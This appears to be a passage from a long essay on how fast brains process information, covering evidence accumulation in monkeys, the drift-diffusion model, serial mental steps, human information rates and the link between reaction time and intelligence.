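Experiments on people give similar results. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined brain scans with scalp recordings and found that recurrent activity affects the early visual cortex first and then an object-selective area, where it shifts activity towards more complex features. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* calls recognition fast and largely bottom-up, but notes that every forward connection in the ventral stream has at least one other connection running alongside it. Most of the disagreement among researchers is now about how much the loops contribute to ordinary recognition, and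 few would claim that they contribute nothing.

### Ten steps or thirty

Counting the synapses on a signal's route gives a minimum number of steps, because the signal cannot skip any cells along the way. Maass counted ten synapses on the route to IT, where typical cells respond by 100 milliseconds in a macaque. An easy image is identifiable at 115 milliseconds, which leaves time for a few more steps. A hard image takes 30 milliseconds longer, enough for two or three more stages, or four to six steps at two cells per stage. Some images in the experiment by Kar and colleagues took about 200 milliseconds, which by the same calculation allows 12 to 17 more steps than an easy image.

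| Image | Time until IT activity identifies the object | Estimated steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 115 ms | 10 to 15 |
| Hard | 145 ms | 15 to 20 |
| Hardest | about 200 ms | 20 to 30 |

The true numbers could be higher if cells within an area exchange signals faster than this. The retina takes the first 20 milliseconds, which leaves 95 for an easy image and 125 for a hard one. Even if each step took only a millisecond, recognition could involve at most about that many steps in a row. Jake Cannell's range of a dozen to a hundred steps for recognising a complicated image therefore looks right, with most images probably near the lower end.

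## Why decisions take longer than recognition

Activity in a monkey's temporal lobe identifies the object in a clear photograph after about 115 milliseconds, but many simple choices take several times as long. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the example of a driver approaching a traffic light. In clear weather the driver can easily tell red from green, but in fog the driver takes longer and sometimes gets it wrong. The brain uses the extra time to collect evidence, and how much of that time a faster brain could save depends on where the evidence comes from.

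### Moving dots

Roitman and Shadlen (2002), in *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, trained two monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots. On each trial, some of the dots moved together towards one of two targets, and the rest moved at random. The monkey answered by looking at one of the targets whenever it was ready, and it got a drink if it was right. The share of dots that moved together ranged from none to 51.2 per cent, which varied the difficulty.

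With the strongest motion, the monkeys were always right and took 423 milliseconds on average. With 3.2 per cent of the dots moving together, they were right 64 per cent of the time and took 806 milliseconds. They had nothing to gain from answering easy trials quickly, because they got no drink until at least 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared. One monkey answered too quickly at first but became more accurate over several weeks as it learned to spend longer on weak motion.

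### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists explain such results by proposing that the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, a process called evidence accumulation. In the simplest version, the drift-diffusion model, the total starts at zero, rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. It moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while noise of strength s shifts it randomly. The brain makes its choice when the total reaches +A, the threshold for the correct answer, or −A, the threshold for the wrong one.

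Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the results, which in these letters are

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2Av ÷ s²))

mean decision time = (A ÷ v) × tanh(Av ÷ s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A measured reaction time also includes the time for the eye to take in the stimulus and for the muscles to respond.

Suppose v and s are both 1. In one millisecond, the drift adds 0.001 to the total and the noise typically moves it by 0.032 in either direction, so a millisecond of evidence is almost useless. After one second, the drift has added 1 and the noise has typically moved the total by 1. After four seconds, the figures are 4 and 2. The drift's contribution grows in proportion to time and the noise's grows with the square root of time, so waiting makes a choice more reliable.

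A higher threshold therefore makes choices slower but more accurate, which is called the speed–accuracy tradeoff. The last two columns of the table show correct answers per minute when everything besides the decision adds 1 or 5 seconds to each trial.

| Threshold A | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Correct per minute, 1 s of other time | Correct per minute, 5 s of other time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
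| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s | 35.6 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 30.0 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 s | 20.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 2.99 s | 15.0 | 7.5 |

Deciding with 98 per cent accuracy takes more than twice as long as deciding with 88 per cent accuracy. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake matters and how soon the next trial comes. Bogacz and colleagues prove that there is always one threshold that gives the most correct answers per unit of time. When only a second separates decisions, that threshold favours speed over accuracy.

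The formulas fit the monkeys' results well. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reprints the monkeys' mean reaction times and counts of right and wrong answers. The model columns in the next table come from a rough hand fit that uses three numbers. In this fit, seeing and moving take 0.325 seconds, a decision with no useful evidence takes another 0.5 seconds on average, and Av ÷ s² rises by 0.1 for each percentage point of dots moving together.

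| Dots moving together | Correct, monkeys | Correct, model | Reaction time, monkeys | Reaction time, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no right answer | 50% | 826 ms | 825 ms |
| 3.2% | 64% | 65% | 806 ms | 809 ms |
| 6.4% | 78% | 78% | 758 ms | 766 ms |
| 12.8% | 94% | 93% | 675 ms | 660 ms |
| 25.6% | over 99% | over 99% | 542 ms | 518 ms |
| 51.2% | 100% | 100% | 423 ms | 423 ms |

The simple model wrongly predicts that errors take as long as correct answers. At 6.4 per cent, the monkeys' errors took about 830 milliseconds and their correct answers 758. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* reports that the basic version fits neither rats nor people. Researchers usually fix this by letting the drift vary from trial to trial, as it might when attention wanders. Errors then come mostly from trials with a weak drift, which are also slow. Letting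 the starting point vary makes errors fast. With these additions, the model fits well enough that psychologists use it to compare people of different ages and test scores (covered in the section on reaction time and intelligence).

### Why waiting pays

Accumulating evidence to a threshold is also the fastest possible way to make a certain kind of choice. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the underlying test during the Second World War, originally to check the quality of manufactured goods, and George Barnard arrived at the same idea independently.

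Suppose a coin comes from one of two bags. Coins from the first land heads 60 per cent of the time, and coins from the second 40 per cent. Each head makes the first bag 1.5 times as likely relative to the second, and each tail does the reverse, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. A lead of eight puts the odds at about 26 to 1, so choosing the favoured bag is right 96 per cent of the time. Tossing until either side leads by eight takes 37 tosses on average, while fixing the number of tosses beforehand takes about 75 for the same accuracy. A fixed number is more than needed when the early tosses are lopsided, and too few when heads and tails stay nearly even.

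Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this test. If the drift rate v and the noise s are both 1, someone who answers on reaching a threshold can be right 88 per cent of the time with an average decision time of 0.76 seconds. Someone who had to answer at a fixed moment would need 1.39 seconds for the same accuracy.

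A brain can apply the test without calculating any probabilities. Cells in the visual cortex respond to motion in a preferred direction, and the difference in firing between cells that prefer opposite directions is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. The brain therefore only has to add up that difference. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of two-way choice and found that five reduce, under the right settings, to the drift-diffusion model, which adds up the difference in evidence. The sixth, a race in which each answer collects its own evidence and ignores the other's, is slower for the same accuracy.

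Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys behaved roughly as expected from the proof. In some blocks of trials they had to watch the dots for a full second before answering. When they could answer at any time, they usually took less than a second, yet they needed about a quarter fewer dots moving together to be right 82 per cent of the time than when they had to wait. The comparison is not quite fair, since a monkey may stop paying attention partway through the required second.

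The proof covers a choice between two hypotheses when the quality of the evidence is known in advance. In the dot task, the difficulty changed at random from trial to trial, so a long wait suggested that the evidence was too weak for more waiting to help much. It could then be better to lower the threshold and move on.

### Rising activity in the parietal cortex

Roitman and Shadlen also recorded from 54 cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. Each cell fires most when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. They put one of the two targets there, so the cell's activity showed how strongly the monkey favored that target.

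About 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the average firing rate began to climb on trials in which the monkey went on to choose the cell's target. It climbed faster when the motion was stronger, rising each second by about 89 spikes per second with the strongest motion and by about 22 when the dots were entirely random. On trials in which the monkey chose the other target, the rate drifted down.

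The firing rates then reached a common level, averaging about 68 spikes a second about 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved to the cell's target, regardless of how strong the motion had been or how long the monkey had taken. This looks like a threshold. When the monkey chose the other target, the cells had no common level at that moment, which suggests that the decision ends when the cells for the chosen target reach the threshold.

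Even with equally strong motion, quicker decisions came from steeper climbs in firing rate. At 6.4 per cent, the rate rose by 53 spikes a second per second on the faster half of trials and by 34 on the slower half. As a rough check on the fit above, the 200 milliseconds before the climb and the 50 after the common level add up to about 250 milliseconds for seeing and moving, reasonably near the fitted 325.

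A single cell could not add up evidence for this long, since its voltage decays within tens of milliseconds. In a model that Bogacz and colleagues describe, cells that favour the same answer excite one another, so the group stays active while new evidence arrives. The groups for the two answers also excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, through which each group suppresses the other.

Recordings alone can't show that LIP makes the decision. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) passed small currents through groups of LIP cells. This made the monkeys choose those cells' target more often and changed how quickly they chose, which is good evidence that LIP activity influences the choice. But *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* argues that preparing the eye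 movement probably drives much of the climb in LIP activity. The monkeys always answered with their eyes, so the usual task can't easily separate judging the motion from getting ready to look.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) had monkeys report when they had decided separately from what they had decided. The monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had finished deciding, which switched off the dots, and later looked at a second target to give their answer. Recordings from 3,566 LIP cells suggest that the two parts of the task involve distinct but coordinated activity.

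### Ramps or jumps

The smooth climb is an average over many trials, and it can appear even if the cell's firing doesn't climb smoothly on any single trial. Suppose that on every trial a cell jumps instantly from 20 to 70 spikes a second, at a random moment between 200 and 700 milliseconds. The average still rises smoothly, by 10 spikes a second every 100 milliseconds. Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that many LIP cells do jump in this way. Shadlen and others disputed their analysis, and Latimer's group defended it.

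Roitman and Shadlen had already looked at trials that lasted at least 700 milliseconds and found that the firing rate was climbing well before the monkey chose. This rules out a jump just before the eye movement, but jumps scattered through the trial would produce the same result.

One cell gives very little information on a single trial. A cell that climbs steadily from 40 to 68 spikes a second over 400 milliseconds fires about 22 spikes, and so does a cell that jumps from 40 to 68 halfway through. The spikes also come irregularly, so telling the two apart depends heavily on statistical assumptions. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* mentions evidence that different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions on artificial data where the right answer is known. Its own recordings of dopamine signals before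 self-timed movements split about evenly between ramps and jumps, though other analyses in the same work favoured ramps.

Recording many cells at once avoids much of this difficulty. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from up to 203 LIP cells at once while monkeys judged moving dots. On individual trials, the combined activity drifted and wandered as the model predicts, and was related to both the choice and its timing. Most of this signal came from a small subset of cells whose preferred place overlapped one of the targets. *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024) compares the method to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of one bird.

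This is stronger evidence about the group of neurons than about individual cells. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that a population's activity can ramp even when each cell's activity jumps, because the number of cells that have jumped grows gradually. The group matters more for the speed of a decision, because its activity takes hundreds of milliseconds to build up whether individual cells ramp or jump. That is far longer than one neural step.

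LIP is also only one of many areas involved. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded across the brains of mice trained to report changes in an ambiguous moving image. After training, small groups of cells in most brain areas accumulated evidence in parallel. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) covers 621,733 cells from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Signals about the image appeared briefly in the visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity ramped up and also reflected the choice.

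### What faster hardware would change

A decision can take a long time without requiring a long chain of steps. Adding up a thousand pieces of evidence in pairs takes only ten rounds if all of them are available at the start. A decision about moving dots takes half a second or more because the evidence arrives gradually. The claims below about faster hardware are inferences from the drift-diffusion model, not experimental results.

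If the world fixes both the drift and the noise, evidence arrives at a set rate, and faster neurons shorten only the time for seeing and moving. In the fit to the monkeys' results, a trial with 3.2 per cent of the dots moving together takes 809 milliseconds, of which the decision takes 484. If everything else took no time, the monkey would answer 1.7 times as fast. With the strongest motion, the decision takes only 98 of 423 milliseconds, so the gain would be about fourfold. Even neurons a million times faster could not exceed these gains.

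If all the evidence and noise come from inside the brain, and the whole process runs k times faster, the drift per second becomes kv and s² becomes ks². The two factors of k cancel in the accuracy formula, while the decision time is divided by k. A decision that took 0.76 seconds would take 0.76 milliseconds on hardware a thousand times faster, with the same 88 per cent accuracy.

Most decisions probably fall between these cases. For a fixed accuracy, decision time is proportional to s² ÷ v², so halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. Faster neurons can average away their own noise, but not the noise in the stimulus. If each source contributes half of s², even infinitely fast neurons would only halve the decision time.

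Some of the noise in the dot experiments seems to come from the monkeys. In a few sessions, Roitman and Shadlen showed them exactly the same pattern of dots repeatedly, and the relative spread of their reaction times fell by only 7 per cent. Some of the remaining variation may come from the eye movement or from lapses of attention, but a machine with faster or less noisy motion detectors could probably beat the monkeys by more than 1.7 times on weak motion. It would still have to wait 40 milliseconds from the start, because the dots that moved together did not reappear in their new places until then.

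*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* describes monkeys judging whether an unchanging checkerboard had more red or more green squares. A still picture like this provides all its information at the start, so taking longer can only average out noise in the monkey's own visual system. Faster neurons, or more of them, could do this averaging sooner.

The same applies to evidence from memory, and Roger Ratcliff introduced his version of the model in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval. Someone trying to remember whether a word was on a list may sample a faint memory many times before answering. Faster hardware could take those samples sooner. In the model, the noise in each sample is independent, but if the memory is wrong, every sample repeats the error, so faster sampling produces the wrong answer sooner.

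## The pace of deliberate thought

Judging which way some dots are moving takes one decision. Reasoning takes many small decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones. Multiplying 47 by 8 mentally, for example, takes four successive steps: finding 7 × 8, remembering the 56, finding 40 × 8, and adding the two results.

### Two tasks at once

Psychologists can learn about one stage of thought by making two tasks compete for it. In a typical experiment, a volunteer hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. A moment later a letter appears, and the volunteer presses a key to identify it. If the letter appears while the volunteer is still dealing with the tone, the key press comes late, typically by a few hundred milliseconds when the gap between tone and letter is very short. This happens even though the tasks use different senses and muscles, and the brain has billions of parts working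 in parallel. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It is unrelated to the refractory period of a neuron, which is about a hundred times shorter.

The usual explanation, which Harold Pashler supported with experiments in 1984, is that a central stage chooses the responses for both tasks, one at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 250 to choose a response and 150 to move, or 500 in all. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the volunteer has perceived it 150 milliseconds after the tone, but the central stage is occupied with the tone until 350. This delay of 200 milliseconds raises the response time for the letter to 700. The delay falls to 100 milliseconds if the gap between tone and letter is 150, and to zero if the gap is 250.

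In 2003, Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur proposed a rival model in which the central stage can divide its capacity between the tasks. Both choices then proceed together, but more slowly. The table assumes that the stage splits its capacity equally, with the same made-up durations and a gap of 50 milliseconds.

| | Response to the tone | Response to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 500 ms | 500 ms |
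| One task at a time | 500 ms | 700 ms |
| Capacity shared equally | 700 ms | 700 ms |

Both models predict the same delay in responding to the letter, so experimenters have to look at the response to the tone, which should also slow down if people share capacity. The answer may lie between the two models. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, describe strict one-at-a-time processing as a first approximation. They cite an experiment in which people added 2 to a number and then compared the result with 5, and seemed to start comparing before they had finished adding.

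Which model is right matters little for the speed of thought, because in both the central stage finishes its 500 milliseconds of work at the same moment. Sharing that stage between tasks therefore gets no more done. Zylberberg and colleagues cite evidence that volunteers can't tell by introspection that their second response was slow.

### The length of a mental step

Several computer models of human thinking represent a thought process as a series of productions, which are rules with a condition and an action, such as "if the goal is to add two numbers and both are in memory, look up their sum". The best known of these models is ACT-R, which psychologists have applied to tasks from children's algebra to air traffic control. By default, a rule in ACT-R takes 50 milliseconds to fire. Zylberberg and colleagues put the average time between successive rules at 200 milliseconds, probably because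 many rules have to wait for a memory to be retrieved or for visual information.

They propose their own theory of how neurons could run such rules. Groups of neurons represent the competing rules and race to a threshold, as LIP cells seem to do in judgments about moving dots, but here the evidence comes from memory as well as the senses. The winning rule changes what is in memory, and the next race begins from there. Each race involves a huge number of neurons working in parallel, but the races happen one after another, and each takes 100 to 250 milliseconds.

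One of the experiments behind the theory timed a two-step task in monkeys. They had to follow a curve from the point they were staring at to a coloured marker at its far end, then find a larger disc of the same colour and look at it. Cells in V1 first responded to the picture after 41 milliseconds. By 192 milliseconds, the cells that responded to the correct curve were firing more strongly than the others, and by 435 milliseconds so were the cells that responded to the correct disc. The second step took about 243 milliseconds. These times record when the results appeared in one visual area, so they show the order of the steps better than the exact length of each.

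| Estimate | Length of a step | Steps per second | Neural steps of 10 ms that fit inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R, one rule firing | 50 ms | 20 | 5 |
| Zylberberg and colleagues, shortest | 100 ms | 10 | 10 |
| ACT-R, average time between rules | 200 ms | 5 | 20 |
| Zylberberg and colleagues, longest | 250 ms | 4 | 25 |

A chain of neurons could pass on about 100 signals a second, so deliberate thought moves 5 to 25 times more slowly than its neurons would allow. Some of the extra time probably makes thought more reliable. Zylberberg and colleagues propose that the threshold at the end of each step turns a noisy total into a definite choice, which limits the build-up of errors that worried von Neumann.

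A long chain of steps is reliable only if errors at each step are rare. If each step goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only 37 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it comes out right 90 per cent of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes each decision take about one and a half times as long.

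### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in January 2025, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to choose among 1,024 equally likely options.

Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If the typist were choosing freely among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits and the rate would be 50 bits a second. But English is very predictable, and someone who has read the text so far needs only about 1 bit on average to settle the next character. The rate is therefore

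2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Meister put it more simply in an interview with the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down sharply when copying random characters. If 10 bits a second were an exact limit, a typist could copy only about two random letters a second, since each carries 4.7 bits.

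They applied the same method to other activities, using published studies and competition records.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
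| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising an object | 30 to 50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving helps to rule out slow fingers as the cause of this low rate. Solvers spend about as long looking at the cube as they do turning it. If their hands were the bottleneck, looking would take much less time. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record-holder who memorized one in 5.5 seconds absorbed about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second.

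The figures range from 5 to 50 bits a second, so "about 10" is only an order of magnitude. That is precise enough for Zheng and Meister's argument because the gap they want to explain is so large. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Rounding that to a billion and dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 100 million. But the ratio depends on where one measures the input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve leaving the eye carries at most 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports another estimate of the retina's output, about 10 million, which would reduce the ratio to a million.

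### Why only one train of thought

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial work. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles through millions of channels at once, from an "inner brain", which combines a few essential bits with goals and memories to choose the next action. The inner brain seems to work on one thing at a time, and they cite the psychological refractory period as evidence. A person at a party follows one conversation, and even a chess grandmaster considers one line of moves at a time.

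They don't think slow or noisy neurons explain this. A neuron conveys about 2 bits with each spike, so a cortical cell firing five times a second transmits 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. They also don't think the brain lacks room for more processing. One model circuit that reproduces simple decisions uses 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

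They tentatively propose an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered small animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If human thought grew out of the machinery for steering, it may have inherited this restriction. They admit that this does not explain how neurons produce it. They also suggest that much of the inner brain may be busy switching between small tasks, such as the 45 involved in making a cup of tea.

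### Balance and skilled movement

Critics have mainly objected that the figure leaves out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He and Andrew Pruszynski made a similar argument in a published comment. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

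Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the rate of 10 bits a second but says it counts only high-level choices, such as which face of a cube to turn next. A skilled cube solver makes a few of these choices a second. For each turn, the solver also positions the fingers, adjusts the grip and corrects for what the fingertips feel, which the rate leaves out.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mostly as a way for the brain to take in and retain information. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to them. Learning that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 takes only about 2 bits. This does not answer an objection about muscles. A rate for balance would also be hard to define, because Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to a task. The letter a typist strikes clearly matters,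 but it is much less clear which of the constant small corrections in a standing person's legs matter.

The objection leaves the figure for reasoning mostly intact. Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

### The rate of speech

Speech seems to be an exception among deliberate activities. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second, nearly four times the typist's rate. A syllable conveys 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable produce fewer syllables a second, so the overall rates are similar.

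Most of the difference from typing comes from how much context the calculation includes. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given the previous half minute or so of speech. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, for example, but it is easy to predict after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Given the preceding speech, a word carried about 4 bits on average, and speech carried about 13 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get the same rate by applying their typing calculation to a narrator speaking 160 words a minute.

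Bergey and DeDeo say that people may predict conversation better than the model does, which would make the true rate lower. They also stress that 13 bits a second is an average for casual talk, not a maximum. The rate varied widely, and much of what people say is filler. Their speakers, at nearly 200 words a minute, also talked faster than Zheng and Meister's typist could type.

### Bits are not steps

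Information rates are a poor guide to how many mental steps a person takes. At five steps a second, 10 bits a second is 2 bits a step, equivalent to choosing among four options. But someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in 30 seconds takes about 150 steps of 200 milliseconds each, and the four-digit answer carries at most 13 bits. That is less than half a bit a second for a task much harder than copying text. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is throughput measured where thought turns into action. Jiang points out that existing measurements leave room for people forming plans faster than that in their heads.

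The length of a mental step is the relevant number for T = D × t. If a step lasts 200 milliseconds, a person completes five a second, and hardware that ran the same process a thousand times faster would complete 5,000. A better design could also use fewer neural steps for each mental step. On the estimates above, that could gain at most a factor of 5 to 25, even if one neural step could do the work of a whole mental step. That seems very unlikely, since a mental step has to search memory and choose a rule. Most of a much larger speed-up would have to come from faster parts.

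Being able to follow several trains of thought at once would help in a different way. A chess player who could consider all 35 or so legal moves at once would examine far more positions in the same time, but would still have to work through each line move by move to look further ahead.

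## Reaction time, inspection time and intelligence

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether people who react faster to simple signals also think better. Nobody has yet sped up a whole mind, so differences in reaction speed between people are the nearest natural test of how speed affects thinking. People who react faster score higher on intelligence tests on average, but the link is modest and it isn't clear that speed causes it.

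### Timing simple mental acts

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to make one fixed response to one expected signal. Choice reaction time is how long they take when several signals are possible and each needs a different response. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured both using a box with a screen and five buttons. In the simple test, volunteers rested a finger on the middle button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared. In the four-choice test, they rested two fingers of each hand on the other buttons and pressed the one whose number appeared. The gap between signals varied from one to three seconds, so volunteers could not predict when the next one would come. Volunteers aged about 50 averaged 318 milliseconds on the simple test and 623 on the four-choice test, so identifying the digit and choosing the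 right finger added about 300 milliseconds.

Both times include the movement of the finger, which inspection time leaves out. Inspection time is the shortest display time at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. The difference between the lines is easy to see, and only the display time varies. A mask then covers the lines, and the volunteer answers without hurrying. Like the flicker threshold, inspection time measures how well a person handles brief signals. The brain keeps working after the lines have gone.

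Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, started with a display of 750 milliseconds. At first, each correct answer shortened the next display by 67 milliseconds and each mistake lengthened it by 201 milliseconds. A mistake undid three correct answers, so the display time settled where the volunteer was right 75 per cent of the time. The steps shrank as the test went on, which gave a finer estimate.

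### How strong the link is

Psychologists measure the link between these times and intelligence with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlations are negative because people with shorter times tend to have higher intelligence scores.

Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, gave 900 people aged about 56 from the Glasgow area a 65-question ability test covering arithmetic, vocabulary, number series and analogies. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to Der and Deary, the review found correlations between reaction time and intelligence ranging from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight signals. For inspection time, Tsukahara and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Grudnik and Kranzler,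 which found a correlation with intelligence of −0.3 in the raw data and about −0.5 after correcting for flaws in the studies.

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The last column of the table assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with test scores | Shared variance | Chance that the quicker of two people scores higher |
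|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time, 900 Scots | −0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Four-choice reaction time, 900 Scots | −0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Reaction time overall, Sheppard and Vernon | −0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| Inspection time, raw | −0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| Inspection time, corrected | −0.5 | 25% | 67% |

IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 15 points. With a correlation of −0.49, someone whose reaction time is one standard deviation faster than average would be expected to score about 7 IQ points above average. Among people with the same reaction time, the standard deviation of IQ scores would still be about 13 points, so knowing someone's reaction time narrows the estimate of their IQ only slightly.

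The choice of volunteers affects these figures. Many studies tested students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which weakens the observed correlation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a raw average of −0.22 across studies, compared with the −0.49 found in Scotland. Broader samples can exaggerate the correlation. Some early inspection-time studies found correlations near −0.9, but they were small and included too many people with very low scores. Mixing ages has the same effect, because older people tend to be slower and also to score lower. Der and Deary found correlations between −0.44 and −0.53 for four-choice reaction time within each of three age groups, but −0.58 when they combined the groups.

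The Scottish ability test also had a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds a question. Someone who thinks no better but works faster would finish more questions, so part of the correlation may be due to the time limit.

### General speed

The simplest explanation is that some brains run faster than others, and that this makes them more intelligent. Tsukahara and colleagues, who doubt it, compare this idea to the clock speed of a computer. Speed could raise intelligence through working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. If an item fades after two seconds, someone who takes 200 milliseconds per mental step can use it for ten steps, and someone who takes 160 can use it for twelve.

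If some brains were faster throughout, for example because their nerve fibres were better insulated, every stage of processing should take less time in those brains. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, tested this prediction by recording the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while 122 volunteers did reaction-time tests, decided whether two letters matched, and decided whether a digit belonged to a set they had just memorised. The recordings show a series of peaks after each stimulus, first from basic visual processing and later from processes such as attention and memory. The researchers compared the timing of these peaks with the volunteers' intelligence test scores.

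In people with higher scores, the later peaks came sooner (a correlation of −0.89) and the earliest peaks came slightly later (0.33). The volunteers' speed on the tests correlated 0.43 with intelligence, close to what other studies find.

This is good evidence against an advantage that applies throughout the brain. The −0.89 deserves more caution. Schubert and colleagues used a statistical model to remove measurement error and day-to-day variation, which makes correlations stronger, and 122 people is a small sample for such a complex model. A simpler version gave −0.78. The timing of the early peaks was also very unreliable between sessions, so the 0.33 could easily change in another sample.

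The speed of nerve fibres may matter less than the general theory requires. Reed and Jensen found in a 1993 paper, listed in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, that choice reaction time and the speed of signals along the visual pathway both correlated with intelligence but apparently not with each other. If faster nerves made people more intelligent by speeding up their reactions, the two should have been correlated.

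### Steadier attention

Two people can be equally quick and still have different average reaction times. Suppose both usually respond in 300 milliseconds, but one loses concentration on one trial in 20 and takes a second. That person's average is 335 milliseconds.

This could explain why people's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones. If intelligence depended on the brain's top speed, the fastest responses should predict it at least as well as the slowest. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, a forum summary of research covering 19 studies and nearly 3,800 participants, reports that the pattern is real but does not work quite as people had assumed.

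Attention may matter for inspection time too, since someone who looks away for a moment will miss a short display. Tsukahara and colleagues describe a study of 31 people that counted mistakes on the longest displays, which anyone paying attention should get right. Allowing for those mistakes cut the correlation between inspection time and IQ from −0.39 to −0.17 on one version of the task. In another small study, volunteers repeated speech aloud while judging the lines. When the experimenters told them to concentrate on the speech, those with higher intelligence scores did worse at the lines, presumably because they followed the instruction better.

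Tsukahara and colleagues tried this with 293 people and many more tests. In one of their tests of attention control, a shape flashes on one side of the screen and the volunteer has to look at the other side to catch a letter. Attention control statistically accounted for the correlation between inspection time and reasoning. People with short inspection times were also better at keeping their attention on an empty spot for up to 12 seconds, while other measures of speed did not predict this ability.

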